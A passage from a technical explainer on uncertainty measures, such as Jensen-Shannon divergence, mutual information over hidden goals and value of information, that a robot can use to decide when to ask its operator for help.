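entropy of the average = average entropy + Jensen-Shannon divergence

This follows from the definition, but a short derivation shows why the gap measures disagreement. Since p̄ is the average of the p_i,

H(p̄) = −(1/N) Σ_i Σ_a p_i(a) log p̄(a)

We can replace log p̄(a) with log p_i(a) − log[p_i(a)/p̄(a)], which gives

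H(p̄) = (1/N) Σ_i H(p_i) + (1/N) Σ_i KL(p_i ‖ p̄)

where KL(p ‖ q) = Σ_a p(a) log[p(a)/q(a)] is the Kullback-Leibler divergence. The Jensen-Shannon divergence is therefore the average KL divergence from each pass to the mean. KL divergence is never negative, so the total entropy is never below the average entropy, and the two are equal only if all the passes are identical. For the junction:

| Units off | Entropy (bits) | KL to the mean (bits) |
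|---|---|---|
| none | 0.32 | 0.33 |
| A | 1.29 | 0.02 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| A and B | 1.30 | 0.75 |
| average | 0.77 | 0.39 |

The pass without unit A spreads probability fairly evenly across the actions, but its distribution is close to the mean, so it adds a lot to the average entropy and almost nothing to the divergence. The pass without units A and B adds the most to both.

The divergence also equals the mutual information between the action and the pass that produced it. Suppose the robot picks one of its passes at random and draws an action from it. An observer who does not know which pass was used has uncertainty H(p̄) about the action. Learning the pass reduces this uncertainty, on average, to the average entropy of the passes, and the divergence is the size of that reduction.

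The divergence is at most the smaller of log N and log K, where N is the number of passes and K is the number of actions, because the information that two variables share cannot exceed the entropy of either one. *Structural Limits of the Information-Theoretic Uncertainty Decomposition* (Christensen, Hannemose and colleagues, 2026) states this bound for classifiers. With three actions, the limit is 1.58 bits for three or more passes. With two passes it is 1 bit, so a robot that calls its operator when the divergence exceeds 1.2 bits would never call.

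### Three cases with two actions

The scores come apart most clearly when there are only two actions, say left and right.

| Passes | Total entropy | Average entropy | Divergence | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all give (0.5, 0.5) | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 | 0 |
| half give (0.9, 0.1), half (0.1, 0.9) | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits | 0.4 |
| all give (0.95, 0.05) | 0.29 bits | 0.29 bits | 0 | 0 |

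When every pass gives the two roads equal probability (0.5, 0.5), both roads may lead to the door, in which case a call wastes the operator's time. Or the address may be missing, in which case the robot should ask for it. No score computed from these distributions can distinguish the two situations. The variation ratio is also unreliable here, because tiny differences between passes determine which action has the highest probability, so the ratio can move between 0 and 0.5 while the distributions barely change.

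When half the passes strongly favour left and half strongly favour right, the robot's choice depends on which units dropout happens to turn off. Deferring makes the most sense here. Total entropy is again 1 bit, so a robot that uses only total entropy cannot distinguish this junction from the previous one.

When every pass gives (0.95, 0.05), all the scores are low and the robot should normally go left. That choice could still be wrong, because all the passes share one set of trained weights.

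Monteiro and colleagues compute the divergence and the average entropy separately for their frozen-lake agents, then add them and compare the sum with a threshold. By the identity above, the sum is the entropy of the average distribution, so an agent using this rule asks for advice as readily in the first case as in the second. They intended ambiguity to count because a language model's general knowledge can help break ties. That is reasonable if ties matter, but if two routes across the ice are equally safe, the agent asks for advice it doesn't need.

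### Which action the passes disagree about

A single score does not show whether the doubt concerns two harmless actions or a harmless one and a dangerous one. Toure and Stephens (2026), in *Not Just How Much, But Where*, divide the divergence among the options with an approximation:

divergence ≈ ½ Σ_a Var[p(a)] / p̄(a)

The variance is taken across passes, and the result is in nats. The formula comes from a second-order expansion of the entropy around the mean, and it shows how the divergence relates to the standard deviation. Converted to bits, it gives 0.35 at the junction, where the exact value is 0.39. The term for "right" contributes just over half of the 0.35 bits, even though "left" has the larger variance, because the formula divides each variance by the action's average probability.

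That division helps with rare actions. An action with an average probability of 0.01 cannot have a variance above about 0.01, however strongly the passes disagree about it, so the variances of common actions can easily outweigh it. But the approximation gets worse when the average probability is small and the samples are skewed. Toure and Stephens compute a skewness check from the same samples to detect this.

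They tested the method on medical deferral, using 39,970 retinal photographs and a classifier that sampled its weights 30 times per image. Missing a case that needs treatment is much worse than a false alarm. Deferring on the terms for the serious grades alone reduced selective risk, a measure of errors on the images the classifier kept, by 34.7% compared with deferring on the whole divergence. A robot could do the same with an action such as crossing the road. However, they found that how the samples were produced mattered at least as much as the choice of score.

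### Pairwise and maximum versions

Some scores compare the passes with each other instead of with their mean. Bykovets and colleagues tested the largest difference between any two passes:

max over i, j of ½[KL(p_i ‖ p_j) + KL(p_j ‖ p_i)]

The paper calls this a Jensen-Shannon divergence, but it is a symmetrised KL divergence, which has no upper limit. For the distributions (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9), it is 2.5 bits, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence is 0.53. If the two passes become more certain, at (0.999, 0.001) and (0.001, 0.999), it rises to 9.9 bits, while the Jensen-Shannon divergence stays below 1.

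Taking the maximum makes the score sensitive to a single odd pass. If 99 passes give (0.9, 0.1) and one gives (0.1, 0.9), the maximum is still 2.5 bits, the same as for an even split, but the Jensen-Shannon divergence falls to 0.025. Extra passes can raise the maximum but never lower it, so a threshold chosen with four passes will produce too many requests with a hundred. In Bykovets and colleagues' tests, the maximum and the standard deviation gave similar results within the margin of error, and they kept the standard deviation because it is simpler. They used only four passes, so rare outliers were unlikely to appear.

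Averaging over all pairs is less extreme. The average of KL(p_i ‖ p_j) equals the Jensen-Shannon divergence plus the average of KL(p̄ ‖ p_i), which reverses the order of the distributions used in the Jensen-Shannon divergence. *Subjective Risk Decomposition* (2026) lists this second term, called reverse mutual information, among the proposed measures of epistemic uncertainty. For the evenly split passes, reverse mutual information is 0.74 bits and the pairwise average is 1.27 bits. Reverse mutual information increases sharply when a pass gives almost no probability to an action that is likely under the others.

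Another option is to measure each pass's divergence from a fixed reference, such as the distribution r that the network gives without dropout. The average of KL(p_i ‖ r) is the Jensen-Shannon divergence plus KL(p̄ ‖ r), which *Subjective Risk Decomposition* calls a "systematic gap". At the junction, r is (0.90, 0.07, 0.03) and the gap is 0.28 bits, which brings the total to 0.67 bits. The gap shows that dropout has shifted the average prediction, not that the passes disagree, so a score meant to measure disagreement should leave it out.

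### Continuous actions

A steering angle has no list of actions to sum over. A policy with continuous actions usually outputs a normal (Gaussian) distribution, with a mean μ_i and a variance σ_i² from each pass. The variance of the combined prediction then splits much as entropy does:

total variance = (1/N) Σ_i σ_i² + (1/N) Σ_i (μ_i − μ̄)²

The first term is the average variance and the second is the variance of the means. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* (2025) uses dropout to compute both for networks that analyse signals from optical pulse sensors. Bykovets and colleagues use the same σ in every state, so only the variance of the means can change. Their score is the standard deviation of the means, averaged over the dimensions of the action.

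Suppose half the passes give steering distributions centered at 20° left and half at 20° right, each with a standard deviation of 5°. The average variance is 25, the variance of the means is 400 and the total is 425. The score matters more than usual here because the average action is straight ahead, which is far from the mean of every pass and may lead into a wall.

These variances are harder to convert into a divergence, because the entropy of a mixture of Gaussians has no exact formula. *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* (2024) describes an approximation that treats the mixture as one wide Gaussian. In one dimension, with equal variances, the divergence is then at most ½ log(total variance / average variance). In the steering example, this bound is 2.0 bits, but the true value is almost exactly 1 bit because the passes form two groups that hardly overlap. The bound can therefore be far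 too high when the outputs form clusters.

Shyam, Jaśkowski and Gomez (2019), in *Model-Based Active Exploration*, avoid the problem by changing the definition of entropy. They use the quadratic Rényi entropy, −ln ∫ p(x)² dx, which does have an exact formula for a mixture of Gaussians. In one dimension the resulting Jensen-Rényi divergence is

−ln[(1/N²) Σ_{i,j} D_ij] − (1/N) Σ_i ln σ_i − ½ ln 2

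D_ij = (σ_i² + σ_j²)^(−1/2) · exp(−(μ_i − μ_j)² / (2(σ_i² + σ_j²)))

For the steering example, this measure gives 0.69 nats, or 1 bit. Shyam and colleagues applied it to an ensemble of networks that predict the next state, and sent their agent where the predictions disagreed. They also reduced the influence of the predicted variances, because in a nearly noiseless environment the agent could waste effort on trivial differences between very small variances. A policy with very narrow output distributions could trigger needless requests in the same way.

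Another option is to divide the range of angles into bins, add up the probability in each bin and use the formulas for discrete actions. The bins must suit the task, because their edges affect which outputs count as agreeing. With bins 10° wide, two very narrow distributions centred at 1° and 9° count as agreement, but two at 9° and 11° count as complete disagreement. Once the bins are narrower than the distributions, halving the bin width adds about 1 bit to both the total entropy and the average entropy, and leaves the divergence almost unchanged. A threshold on total entropy therefore depends much more on bin width than a threshold on divergence does.

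The entropy-based scores don't measure how far apart the actions are. If the two groups of passes moved from 20° to 60° either side of straight ahead, the divergence would still be about 1 bit, but the variance of the means would be nine times as large. Variance is therefore the better score when a larger difference in the action means a worse mistake.

### Error from a small number of passes

A small N makes the divergence noisy and, on average, too low. The program computes p̄ from the same passes it compares with p̄, so those passes are closer to p̄ than to the average over all possible masks, and with only one pass the divergence is always zero.

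Suppose each pass is equally likely to give (0.9, 0.1) or (0.1, 0.9), so the true divergence is 0.53 bits. Four passes split evenly three times in eight, and the score is then correct. Half the time they split three to one, and the score is 0.41. One time in eight they all agree, and the score is zero even though the robot should certainly ask at this junction. The average score is also 0.41, about a quarter too low. In general, by the variance approximation above, the score is too low on average by about 1/N of the true value, or 10% for 10 passes and 1% for 100, while the average entropy has no such bias.

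Christensen and colleagues correct their estimates with the jackknife, which recomputes the score with each sample left out in turn and uses the change to estimate the bias. The correction matters less for deferral if engineers choose the threshold with the same N that the robot will use, because the bias then affects both the score and the threshold. The correction does not help with the one visit in eight when all four passes agree. Masksembles avoids this sampling error because its few fixed masks are the whole ensemble.

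Christensen and colleagues also found that when the average entropy is below 1/N bits, some values of the divergence are impossible. Suppose three of four passes are completely certain of left and the fourth gives right a probability of 0.1. The average entropy is then 0.12 bits and the divergence is 0.05, the highest possible for four distributions over two actions with the same total entropy. They proved this limit for two actions and conjecture that it holds for more than two, which their simulations support.

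When every pass is nearly certain of the same action, the divergence is therefore smaller than the average entropy, whatever the policy has learned. It can be far larger than the average entropy if confident passes choose different actions. In the image classifiers that Christensen and colleagues trained, the share of total entropy due to divergence fell as networks grew, to about 20% in the largest, and rose with the number of samples. A difference in this share between two policies may therefore reflect their size and N instead of their knowledge.

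### Do the two terms separate epistemic from aleatoric uncertainty?

Researchers usually treat the average entropy as aleatoric uncertainty and the divergence as epistemic uncertainty. They reason that each sample represents one network that might be correct. If we knew which one was correct, only its entropy would remain, so the rest of the total must come from not knowing. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* still describes this as standard practice in 2026. Many researchers dispute what the two terms measure, though nobody disputes the identity itself.

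In *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning*, Wimmer, Sale and colleagues (2022) consider a learner that has no information and so assigns equal likelihood to every probability of going left, from 0 to 1. Its uncertainty should be almost entirely epistemic, but the formulas give an average entropy of 0.72 bits and a divergence of only 0.28. The divergence reaches its maximum of 1 bit when half the candidate policies are certain of left and half are certain of right, even though that learner has already ruled out a random answer. They conclude that the divergence reflects conflict more than ignorance. An agent can still use conflict as a reason to ask for help, but it should not treat a low divergence as proof that it has learned what to do.

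Their experiments support this. When they trained image classifiers on growing shares of the data, the average entropy fell in three of four cases, although the noise in the data had not changed. When they shrank the images to 3 × 3 pixels, accuracy fell sharply, and the divergence stayed low and nearly flat for most of the methods.

One criticism from Wimmer and colleagues seems mistaken. They argue that the divergence can fail to rise when the samples spread out around the same mean, and *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) repeats the point. But entropy is concave, so this spreading leaves the total entropy unchanged and cannot raise the average entropy, which means the divergence must rise or stay the same. Wimmer and colleagues' example compares two distributions with different means.

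Bickford Smith and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty*, treat the two terms as estimates. The average entropy estimates the uncertainty that would remain after unlimited data, and the divergence estimates how much would disappear. Both can be badly wrong when data are scarce, because they rely on future data simulated by the model. In simple models with known exact answers, the divergence was a better guide to how much the next observation would reveal about the model's parameters than to the long-run reduction in uncertainty. Bickford Smith and colleagues suggest this is why the divergence works well for choosing training examples even when it predicts the long-run reduction poorly.

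*Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* reports a more direct failure, in an experiment that closely matches the second of the three cases. A hidden coin toss sets the probability of an outcome to 0.9 or 0.1, and the training data contain no information about the toss. The true divergence is 0.53 bits, or 0.368 nats. The score from ensembles of eight small networks fell from 0.231 nats to 0.00035 as training continued. Each network had learned the best single answer, (0.5, 0.5), so they all agreed, and the score matched the first case even though the second was correct. Dropout within one such network would probably fail too, since that network has learned the same answer.

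Researchers also disagree about what a correlation between the two terms means. *A systematic evaluation of uncertainty quantification techniques in deep learning* accepts some correlation, because ambiguous examples are often rare in the training data, but argues that it should be low. Toure and Stephens cite a 2026 proof by de Jong and colleagues that valid estimates must be correlated, so correlation alone is not evidence of failure. A better test is whether each term responds to the right cause, but the results are mixed. When Christensen and colleagues left three classes out of training and used the scores to detect them, the average entropy often did better than the divergence, the opposite of what the terms' labels suggest.

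Those who keep the divergence mostly justify it by its results. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) acknowledges its drawbacks but uses it because it has worked for choosing training data and detecting errors and unfamiliar inputs. Others prefer to replace it. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* uses the variance of each class probability, which does not change when all the samples shift by the same amount. Toure and Stephens reply that this property makes variance so weak for rare classes.

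The usual uncertainty labels fit policies less well than they fit classifiers. A cloned policy predicts what the demonstrator would do, so its average entropy can at least estimate how much demonstrators vary. In a policy trained by reward, the average entropy partly reflects the entropy bonus and ties between good actions, so calling it aleatoric is misleading. Bickford Smith and colleagues would instead measure uncertainty as the loss the agent expects if it takes the action that looks best. At the park, where both roads lead to the door, that loss is close to zero although the entropy is about 1 bit. Computing this loss requires an estimate of how each action will turn out, which a policy network alone does not provide.

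## Measuring how much a decision depends on a hidden variable

Dropout sampling varies the network while keeping the observation fixed. When the uncertainty comes from a missing fact, such as the parcel's address, we can instead keep the network fixed and vary the input that represents that fact. The policy is then π(a | s, z), where s is the state and z is an input whose true value is unavailable to the robot when it acts. The score measures how much the action distribution changes with z.

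### What the hidden variable can be

The input z can stand for several kinds of quantity, which call for different responses when the score is high.

| z | Example | Useful response to a high score |
|---|---|---|
| A person's goal | the address on the parcel | ask the person, or watch what they do |
| The context | whether the gate is locked today | go and look |
| A style of behaviour | which side of the pavement to use | usually none |
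| An epistemic index | which of ten networks to run | get the action from an expert, or train further |

Goals and contexts are facts that someone could look up. *Learning to Look* (Dass, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes a robot whose context included the time on a clock, which determined the drink it should serve. *C-IDS* (Shi, Dorothy and Fu, 2026) describes a robot on a line of seven cells, where the hidden context determines which end has the valuable target and which has a detector to avoid. The context stays the same for a whole episode, so it is worth using a move to sense where the detector is.

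*Epistemic Neural Networks* (Osband, Wen and colleagues, 2021) defines a network that takes an ordinary input and an epistemic index z, drawn at random from a fixed distribution. The index has no true value to discover. Each value of z gives one plausible prediction, and variation across values indicates uncertainty that more data might resolve. Several familiar methods fit this definition. In an ensemble of K networks, z is a number from 1 to K that picks a member (*Approximate Thompson Sampling via Epistemic Neural Networks*, 2023). In dropout sampling, z is the dropout mask.

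Osband and colleagues use the example of a drawing that could be a rabbit or a duck, where the network gives each label a probability of 0.5. If people see the drawing differently, one person's label doesn't help predict the next person's, but if the network only lacks training, the first label should determine the second. A joint prediction for two labels distinguishes these cases. When every index gives 0.5, each of the four possible pairs of labels has a probability of 0.25. When half the indices give rabbit a probability of 1 and the other half give duck a probability of 1, the two matching pairs get 0.5 each and the mixed pairs get zero. The equivalent question at the junction is whether one expert demonstration would change the robot's prediction of what the expert will do there next time.

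Separate networks are expensive to run, so Osband and colleagues add a small network, the epinet, to a large one:

f(x, z) = μ(x) + σ(φ(x), z)

Here μ(x) is the output of the large network, φ(x) is a set of its internal features, and σ is the epinet, which is the sum of a trained part and a fixed random part. The large network runs once per input, and only the epinet runs again for each z. On ImageNet, this design gave better joint predictions than an ensemble of 100 networks, with fewer parameters than two of those networks. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies an epinet to estimates of the reward each action will bring, and relies on the fixed part to keep those estimates cautious where the recorded data are sparse.

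### The belief-weighted divergence

The calculation takes four steps.

1. List the plausible values of z and give each a probability b(z), so that the probabilities sum to one. This distribution is the belief.
2. Run the policy on the current state once for each value.
3. Average the action distributions, weighted by the belief: p̄(a) = Σ_z b(z) π(a | s, z).
4. Subtract the weighted average of the separate entropies from the entropy of p̄:

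D = H(p̄) − Σ_z b(z) H(π(· | s, z))

This is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, weighted by the belief instead of equally. It equals the mutual information between the action and z, by the same identity as for dropout passes, so it measures how many bits about the action the robot would gain, on average, by learning z.

Suppose the address is on either the left or the right road, and at the junction the policy for each address picks the correct side with probability 0.95. In the narrow corridor leading to the junction, the policy goes forward whatever the address.

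| Place | Belief (left, right) | Entropy of the average (bits) | Average entropy (bits) | Divergence (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Junction | 0.5, 0.5 | 1.00 | 0.29 | 0.71 |
| Junction | 0.9, 0.1 | 0.58 | 0.29 | 0.30 |
| Junction | 0.99, 0.01 | 0.32 | 0.29 | 0.04 |
| Corridor | 0.5, 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

In the corridor, the robot knows no more about the address than it does at the junction, but the address doesn't affect its decision yet, so it can put off asking. It might see the house number on the way. Waiting is a drawback if the operator is slow to answer, and a robot that can predict its route could compute the divergence for the states ahead and call before it needs the answer. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026), on agents doing long tasks, points out that work on several decision-theoretic frameworks predicted that timing matters but did not measure how much.

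The 0.30 bits is an average over two outcomes. The robot's action distribution shifts by 0.06 bits of KL divergence if it learns that the address is on the left, as it expected, and by 2.42 bits if it learns that the address is on the right. This average cannot exceed the entropy of the belief, which is 0.47 bits when the belief is 0.9 to 0.1, so a threshold of 0.5 bits would rule out a call at that belief.

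Mutual information is symmetric, so it also measures how much the action would reveal about z. If the robot is following a resident who knows the address and picks roads as the policy does, seeing the resident take one step to the left raises the robot's belief in left from 0.5 to 0.95. The entropy of that belief falls from 1 bit to 0.29, a drop of 0.71 bits. Watching the resident in the corridor would reveal nothing about z.

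KL divergence is less convenient here too, because it has no upper limit. *Machine Theory of Mind* (2018) measured how changes in an environment altered agents' behaviour. It reports generally similar results with KL and Jensen-Shannon divergence, but more variance with KL. Dass and colleagues averaged the KL divergence over all pairs of sampled contexts, and needed a threshold of 0.5 for discrete actions and 100,000 for continuous ones.

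The exact divergence may be hard to compute for continuous actions, but it has a simple lower bound. Any set of actions, such as all steering angles to the left, has a probability under each value of z. An argument in *Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) shows that the divergence in nats is at least twice the variance of those probabilities. At the junction with equal belief, the probabilities of going left are 0.95 and 0.05, so their variance is 0.2025 and the bound is 0.405 nats, or 0.58 bits. The true divergence is 0.71 bits.

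### Finding the states where goals disagree

Goyal, Islam and colleagues (2019) used this quantity in *InfoBot* to find what they call decision states. They averaged the policy over all goals to get a default policy, which describes what the agent would do without knowing the goal, and measured how far the policy for the actual goal departs from it. In a T-shaped maze with a goal at each end of the crossbar, only the junction is a decision state.

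They also subtract the divergence, multiplied by a weight β, from the reward during training. This probably makes the divergence a better guide to when the robot should ask. A policy trained without this penalty may vary with the goal for no good reason. For instance, the robot might keep to the left of the corridor whenever the address is on the left, which would give a positive score where it has nothing to ask. With the penalty, training favors policies that use the goal only where doing so increases the reward by more than the penalty.

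The penalty also helped agents in new places. Goyal and colleagues trained agents to find an object in one of nine small connected rooms and then enlarged the rooms. The agent with the penalty succeeded 81% of the time in medium rooms and 61% in large ones, compared with 56% and 36% for a standard goal-conditioned agent. The same architecture without the penalty reached only 44% and 24%, so the gain did not come from the architecture. In another test, new agents earned a bonus for visiting decision states while exploring. They succeeded 85% of the time in mazes of five rooms, compared with 54% for the best alternative, which rewarded curiosity. In mazes of three rooms, two simpler methods did slightly better, succeeding 95% of the time compared with 90%.

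An InfoBot agent always reads its goal, so it never saves the effort of obtaining it. *The Variational Bandwidth Bottleneck* (2020) trains a policy that decides from its ordinary input whether to access the goal, which is closer to a robot deciding whether to call. *Learning to Share and Hide Intentions using Information Regularization* (2018) uses the same mutual information to train agents that either reveal their goals to others through their actions or conceal them.

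*Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition* (Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues, 2026) applies the measure to people. The robot has a set of policies for each goal a person might have, and scores a state by summing the differences between the action distributions for every pair of goals. States that score above a threshold are critical decision points, and the robot tries to bring the person to one. For example, when salad and stew are both possible, it finishes fetching the ingredients they share, so that the person's next move is to put the kale in either the bowl or the pan.

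The method was tested on simulated cooking with 30 recipes. A robot and a simulated person took turns, and only the person knew the dish. A meal took 18.7 steps on average if nobody made a mistake. The full method added 0.70 steps, compared with 7.02 for a planner that maximised information gain and 11.0 for one that only updated its beliefs from what it saw. A version that scored disagreement in the current state and ignored earlier actions added 9.46, so measuring disagreement was not enough by itself. The full method also kept track of earlier actions, favoured actions useful for many recipes, and in this task compared beliefs about the goal instead of comparing action distributions directly.

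A game of hide-and-seek tested the disagreement score more directly. The seeker computed in advance where the hider's six to eight possible routes diverged most, and drove the hider towards those places. In all four simulated environments, it caught the hider faster than a seeker that explored at random or one that simply chased the hider. On real robots, with a researcher steering the hider, it took 27 steps on average. The random seeker took 39 more steps than that, and the chasing seeker took 24 more.

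The pairwise sum of Ghose and colleagues leaves out the robot's belief, which makes it convenient for drawing up a map before anyone has acted but less suitable for deciding whether to ask now. Once the robot is 99% sure of the left address, the two policies at the junction differ as much as before, but the belief-weighted divergence has fallen to 0.04 bits because the answer probably won't change what the robot does.

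Dass and colleagues used the score while the robot was working. An ensemble of image encoders produces several estimates of the context, and the manipulation policy gives an action distribution for each. If the distributions differ too much, a second policy takes over and gathers information, by moving the camera or opening a drawer, until the score falls below the threshold. In the cooking task, the robot needed to look at the diner, the clock and the serving area at different stages, and no one had to program when it should look at each. The method beat all the alternatives on three simulated tasks and two real ones, although the real tasks had only ten runs each. One alternative moved the camera at random but used the same score to decide when to stop. It did reasonably well on the simpler stages, which suggests that the score was a usable signal that the robot had seen enough.

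### Counting distinct behaviours

Researchers also use this mutual information to measure variety. If z is a style code, two raised to the power of the mutual information in bits gives an effective number of behaviours. Four equally common styles that always choose different actions give 2 bits, or four behaviours. Two equally common styles that each pick their own side with probability 0.95 give 0.71 bits, or 1.6 behaviours rather than two, because they sometimes choose the same side.

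*Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (Longhini, Emukpere et al., 2026) applies the idea to robot policies, such as diffusion policies, that turn random noise into actions. Such a policy may have learned from its demonstrators to grasp a cup from either side, and further training by reward often leaves it with only one of these grasps. The mutual information between the noise and the action is positive whenever different noise values give different action distributions, but it can overcount distinct behaviors, because an arm with spare joints can move them in many ways that all take the hand along the same path.

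They therefore measure how much a style code z reveals about the states the robot visits. A classifier q(z | s) tries to guess the code from the state, and the average of

log q(z | s) − log p(z)

is a lower bound on the mutual information, where p(z) is the probability of drawing each code. With two equally common codes and a classifier that is right 95% of the time, and says so, the bound is 0.71 bits. Longhini and colleagues first train a small network to turn each code into noise that produces a recognisable behaviour, and then add the expression above to the task reward. In their robotic manipulation tasks, this gave higher success rates than the usual fine-tuning methods and preserved more of the variety. They train the policy to keep this number high. For a robot deciding whether to call its operator, the same number would be a false alarm.

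### Harmless differences and shared mistakes

Suppose a style code selects a direction round the park, clockwise or anticlockwise, and the robot goes that way with probability 0.95. The divergence is 0.71 bits, the same as for a missing address, even though both routes lead to the door.

One remedy is to average over styles before comparing goals, as Ghose and colleagues do with the set of policies for each goal. The split is exact. If G is the goal, W the style and A the action, then in any state

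I(A; G, W) = I(A; G) + I(A; W | G)

Suppose the robot chooses both a road and a side of the pavement, which gives it four possible actions. The address determines the road, the style determines the side, and every combination is equally likely. The total uncertainty about the action is 2 bits, but only the 1 bit that comes from the address is a reason to ask.

The same split can distinguish uncertainty caused by a missing fact from uncertainty caused by a lack of training. The robot runs each possible address through several dropout masks and averages the results for each address. The divergence between those averages measures how much the decision depends on the address, while disagreement between masks for the same address indicates a lack of training. The robot should ask where the parcel is going if the uncertainty comes mainly from the missing address, and which way to turn if it comes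 mainly from a lack of training, since the address alone would not help then. With 5 addresses and 20 masks, this takes 100 passes.

Shi and colleagues instead decide which differences matter by their effect on reward. They treat two contexts as equivalent, and remove one, if the best policy for each loses at most a small amount of reward ε when used in the other. This would merge the clockwise and anticlockwise routes round the park. The method requires knowing how much reward each policy earns in each context.

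A score of zero can be just as misleading. If a bridge has collapsed since training and both possible addresses lie beyond it, the policy drives forward for either address and the divergence is zero. The divergence is also zero if the policy has learned to ignore z. For example, if every parcel for the right-hand road came in a red box during training, the network could have learned to choose the road by the colour of the box, and changing the address input would not change its decision.

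The true value of z may also be missing from the belief. If the address is straight ahead but the robot considers only left and right, it can become certain of one of them and stop asking. The updated belief doesn't reveal this problem, because Bayes' rule rescales it to sum to one after every observation. Suppose a resident's action has probability 0.01 if the address is on the left and 0.001 if it is on the right. Starting from equal belief, the robot becomes 91% sure of left, although the action was unlikely under either address. The total probability of the observation before rescaling, 0.0055, is a better warning sign than the updated belief.

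Ghose and colleagues assume that the robot has the full list of goals and that the person never changes goal partway through. In *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026), a language model proposes possible intentions from the conversation and revises the list as the conversation continues. This can add a missing value but isn't guaranteed to. Even with a complete list, the robot can still be confident in the wrong value. When Dass and colleagues added noise to the camera images, their encoders became overconfident about particular contexts, and the robot went ahead with the wrong actions.

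### The cost of not knowing

The divergence takes no account of stakes. Decision theory does, through the value of information, which is the difference between what an agent can expect to earn after learning z and what it can expect to earn now. Let U(z, a) be the payoff of action a when the hidden variable is z. An agent that must act now does best with

V(b) = max_a Σ_z b(z) U(z, a)

and the value of learning z exactly is

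Σ_z b(z) max_a U(z, a) − V(b)

Suppose the robot receives no penalty for taking the correct road and a fixed penalty for taking the wrong one. Without the address, it takes the road more likely to be correct and receives the penalty whenever that road is wrong.

| Belief in left | Divergence (bits) | Value of the address if a wrong turn costs 1 | Value if it costs 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.5 | 50 |
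| 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.1 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 1 |

If the penalty for a call is 0.3, the robot should call only in the first row when the penalty for a wrong turn is 1, but in all three rows when that penalty is 100. No single threshold on the divergence produces both decisions.

The divergence D, measured in nats, still limits how much the robot can lose on average by not knowing z. If the loss on any turn is at most L, following the belief-weighted average policy instead of the policy for the true z adds at most L√(D/2) to the average loss. This follows from Pinsker's inequality, which also gives the lower bound for continuous actions. With equal belief and L = 100, the limit is about 50 and the actual added loss is 45. A low divergence is therefore reassuring if mistakes do little harm and the policy for each z is good, but not if a single mistake could be very harmful.

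Information about z can also have no value for the decision. Suppose the robot is 90% sure of left and its operator names the correct side 90% of the time. An answer of "left" raises its belief in left to about 99%, and an answer of "right" lowers it to 50%. Going left is still at least as good as going right after either answer, so the call has no value, although the answer carries 0.21 bits of information about the address. *Active Reinforcement Learning* (2020), on agents that incur a penalty for observing rewards, notes this difference between the value of perfect information and the value of a limited sample. It adds that agents should never accept the penalty to learn the reward of a state they cannot avoid, since the answer could not change what they do.

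*A Generalized Acquisition Function for Preference-based Reward Learning* (2024) raises a similar objection to the standard way of choosing questions when a robot learns what people want. The standard method picks the question expected to reveal the most about the parameters of the person's reward function. This may be the wrong objective if the robot does not need to know all of those parameters.

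Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Value of Information*, built the calculation into language-model agents. The model lists possible intentions, gives each a probability, predicts how the user would answer a candidate question, and updates the probabilities for each answer y. The value of a question q is

VoI(q) = Σ_y p(y | q, b) V(b_y) − V(b)

where b_y is the belief after answer y. The agent asks the best question if its value exceeds the cost to the user. To vary the stakes, they used a guessing game in which naming an animal was worth 1 and a medical diagnosis was worth 10. Across this game, flight booking and online shopping, the method matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. The alternatives included a confidence threshold that needed separate tuning for each task and each question cost.

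Nguyen-Hien and colleagues obtained similar results on household tasks with a simulated user. Their assistant satisfied 56% to 59% of the user's preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and asked about a fifth as many questions as that model. It also did about 6 points better than an assistant that always asked.

Both methods get their payoffs from outside the policy. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a language model to score how well each action would suit each possible intention, so errors in those scores become errors in the value of asking. The divergence needs no payoffs, which is the main practical reason to use it. The value calculation can also account for later corrections. In a question-answering test where users could easily correct a wrong answer, Nguyen-Hien and colleagues' assistant often calculated that a clarifying question would gain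 nothing over answering at once. Similarly, if a wrong turn adds a few metres to the robot's route and a resident will wave it back, the robot can find out the address by going left.

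## Using past success rates and moving averages

A robot that has made many deliveries has a record of how they turned out. A moving average of those outcomes gives a confidence score.

### Two kinds of average

The fixed-window average is the share of successes in the last w episodes:

c(t) = [s(t) + s(t−1) + … + s(t−w+1)] / w

where s(t) is 1 if episode t succeeded and 0 if it failed. Every episode in the window has the same weight, and an episode stops counting as soon as it leaves the window.

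The exponential average needs only one stored number:

c(t) = (1 − a) c(t−1) + a s(t)

Here a, between 0 and 1, is the weight of the newest episode. If a is 0.1 and the average is 0.9, a failure lowers the average to 0.81 and a success raises it to 0.91. Substituting the formula into itself shows that the previous episode has weight a(1 − a), the one before that a(1 − a)², and so on. Old episodes never drop out, but they soon have very little weight. Lucas and Saccucci (1990), in *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Schemes*, credit the method to Roberts, who introduced it in 1959 to detect changes in a process such as a production line. The same formula can smooth an uncertainty score from step to step within an episode.

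The exponential average also needs a starting value, which has weight (1 − a)^t after t episodes. If it starts at zero, a robot that succeeds 90% of the time has an expected average of only 0.59 after ten episodes, and needs 15 for the expected average to pass 0.7. This bias is cautious because it makes a new robot defer until it has built up a record. Dividing c(t) by 1 − (1 − a)^t removes the bias but makes early scores erratic, since a success in the first episode gives a corrected average of 1. Montana State University's lecture notes *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts* instead start from a target value or the average of some preliminary data. A robot could start from its success rate in testing, if the test routes resembled the ones it will travel.

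### Noise and delay

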